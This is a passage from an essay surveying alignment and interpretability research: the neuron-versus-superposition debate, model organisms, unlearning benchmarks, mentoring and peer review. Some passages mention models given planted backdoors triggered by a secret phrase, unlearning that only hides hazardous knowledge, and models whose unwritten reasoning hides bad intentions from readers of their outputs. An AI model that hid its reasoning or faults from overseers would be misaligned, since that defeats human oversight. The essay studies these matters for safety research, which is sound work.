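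Reis and La Cava want researchers to combine the approaches, as the immune system combines several defences that fail in different ways. Their evidence for the division comes mainly from earlier reviews that complain about separate terminologies, and they don't measure how much the groups collaborate. Some of the separation is practical, because researchers without access to a model's internals can only study its behaviour. The dispute between behaviourists and cognitive psychologists was more fundamental, because strict behaviourists limited themselves to behaviour on principle, whereas most people who test chatbots would examine the internals if they could.

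The problem itself may be bringing the two groups together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models because their outputs reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning will therefore reveal fewer bad intentions.

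### Is a neuron the right thing to study?

Even researchers who look inside networks disagree about what they are looking at. The obvious things to study are neurons, the simple units that connectionists used, and a large language model has millions of them. Around 2020 many researchers gave up on studying neurons because most of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron serves many concepts. Researchers then trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, and studied the results instead of the neurons.

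In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the original evidence and now thinks he misread it. He separates each neuron's positive activity from its negative activity. He estimates that in one open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many of the odd combinations a neuron responds to arise because its job grew from a simpler one. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

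Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which means roughly that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for what a model does. They trace the old doubt about using neurons this way to Paul Smolensky, the connectionist who answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron adds the word "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, two cases that seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

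The dispute continued over how to measure "clean". In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. When they switched off all but the most active 8% or so of the neurons in the parts of a model that handle each word, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Less than three weeks later, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported how many neurons each of 23 models needs to keep the rise in error within that same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 38% of its neurons, about 14,000, for each word or piece of a word. The largest needs only 22%, but it has so many more neurons that this comes to about 286,000.

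Both sides could be right, because Cammarata's estimate concerns what each neuron means and the reply concerns how many neurons a model uses at once. Every neuron might have a single job that a person could describe, and the model might still use too many of them together for anyone to follow. Cammarata warns that his estimate depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. Geneticists before Morgan were similarly unsure what the units of heredity were.

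Other researchers think the argument misses something more basic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admires the Goodfire research but points out that people originally looked inside networks partly to explain harmful behaviour in unexpected situations and predict it before it happens. Good descriptions of how neurons respond to familiar text might not help much with that. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its old aim of breaking a network down into parts and explaining how they all interact. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic research. A practical problem has changed what the team studies, even though the theoretical question remains unsettled.

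These people still work on the same subject despite their disagreement. They can run the same open models, and inneratom-ai tested Goodfire's claim using Goodfire's own limit. As in the quarrel over children's verbs, the two sides shared enough facts and methods to argue productively.

### How to judge a result

Without a shared theory, alignment researchers can still judge work partly by agreed test cases. Some of these are "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where researchers study fruit flies to learn about heredity in general. In alignment, the organism is a model deliberately given a known fault, such as misbehaving whenever a secret phrase appears. Anybody with a new method can test whether it finds the fault. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used such models to show that individual neurons can help an auditor discover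 hidden behaviour. In other tests, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone who still believes in superposition can accept these results and use whichever tool works better.

A common test case can also mislead everyone who uses it. Much of the early evidence against interpreting networks one neuron at a time came from a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed impossible to make sense of. Cammarata blames the network's design. When he trained versions of it with ordinary later improvements, without making them larger or giving them more data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers drew conclusions about neural networks in general from one that was unusually messy. With a good theory, they might have known which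 of its features were peculiar. Faults that researchers plant deliberately carry a similar risk, because a fault that arises by itself could look quite different inside the network.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, let people compare methods by a single number. Developers use one benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge to check whether they have made a model forget it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that still contains the knowledge can get the same score as one that has lost it. Reis and La Cava describe a similar failure in medicine, where models trained on text containing misinformation did as well on common medical benchmarks as models trained on clean text. To notice the difference, a tester needs some idea of what forgetting or knowing involves, which the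 benchmark does not provide.

Researchers also judge work by the agenda it belongs to. An agenda is a plan that sets out what its supporters think the danger is, which research would reduce it, and why. Like Lakatos's research programmes, it gives a group shared questions and a standard of progress. Members can then build on each other's results without convincing outsiders first. Agendas work badly as a standard for judging research across groups. According to *AI Safety is Challenging*, some researchers' agendas "seem scarcely useful to others", so supporters of one agenda may see no value in another's successes. Employers can also change an agenda for reasons that have little to do with its scientific record, though Lindsey did publish the reasons for Anthropic's change.

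### Teaching newcomers

Physics students learn largely by working through solved problems. *AI Safety is Challenging* teaches newcomers to alignment that the field is pre-paradigmatic, that many of its main terms are hard to define, and that progress is hard to measure. This is honest and may protect students from taking one school's assumptions for facts, but it gives them few solved cases to imitate. Cognitive science never had an agreed curriculum either, but its students could take most of their courses in disciplines that did. Newcomers who learn mainly how researchers disagree may also conclude that the natural way to contribute is to found another school, much as the critic of the pre-paradigmatic label feared.

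Fellowships partly make up for the lack of a shared theory by giving researchers a mentor. Jasmine Shone did her research on neurons in a programme for fellows at Anthropic. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) wrote *Slouching Towards Interpretability* as a mentored member of another programme, the Iliad Fellowship. The essay starts from an idea borrowed from evolutionary biology, that groups of neurons that work together, called circuits, might compete for survival while a network trains, as organisms do under natural selection. But it concludes that the hard part is defining a circuit, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. It also looks to neuroscience and the study of dynamical systems for help.

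This is a good example of what people can bring from other disciplines. The borrowed theory showed that specialists had been using a term without defining it, though it didn't solve the problem. A mentor can tell a newcomer which of many such ideas are worth pursuing and pass on judgement that is hard to put in a textbook. But the newcomer learns only one mentor's judgement. If every fellow adopts an established researcher's outlook, fellowships will reproduce the existing schools and their disagreements.

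Peer review has come late to much of this work. The study by Arora and colleagues was reviewed at a large machine learning conference, where reviewers can check the experiments without having a view on whether AI will take over. Cammarata published his essay on a company website as "a working hypothesis", and replies appeared on a public forum within weeks. That is faster than a journal could manage, but nobody on a forum has to answer criticism, and the reply from inneratom-ai at first drew no comments.

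The new Alignment Journal is trying to combine speed with formal review. It accepts papers in any format, pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its boards include the philosopher Seth Lazar, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, Christiano, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game. The published summaries could help readers from other schools see what a result depends on, but they can't give reviewers a common standard for deciding whether it matters. Reviewers will need one to judge papers such as an early submission that assesses 23 proposed ways to control a superintelligent system, including debate, assistance games, interpretability and a shutdown button.
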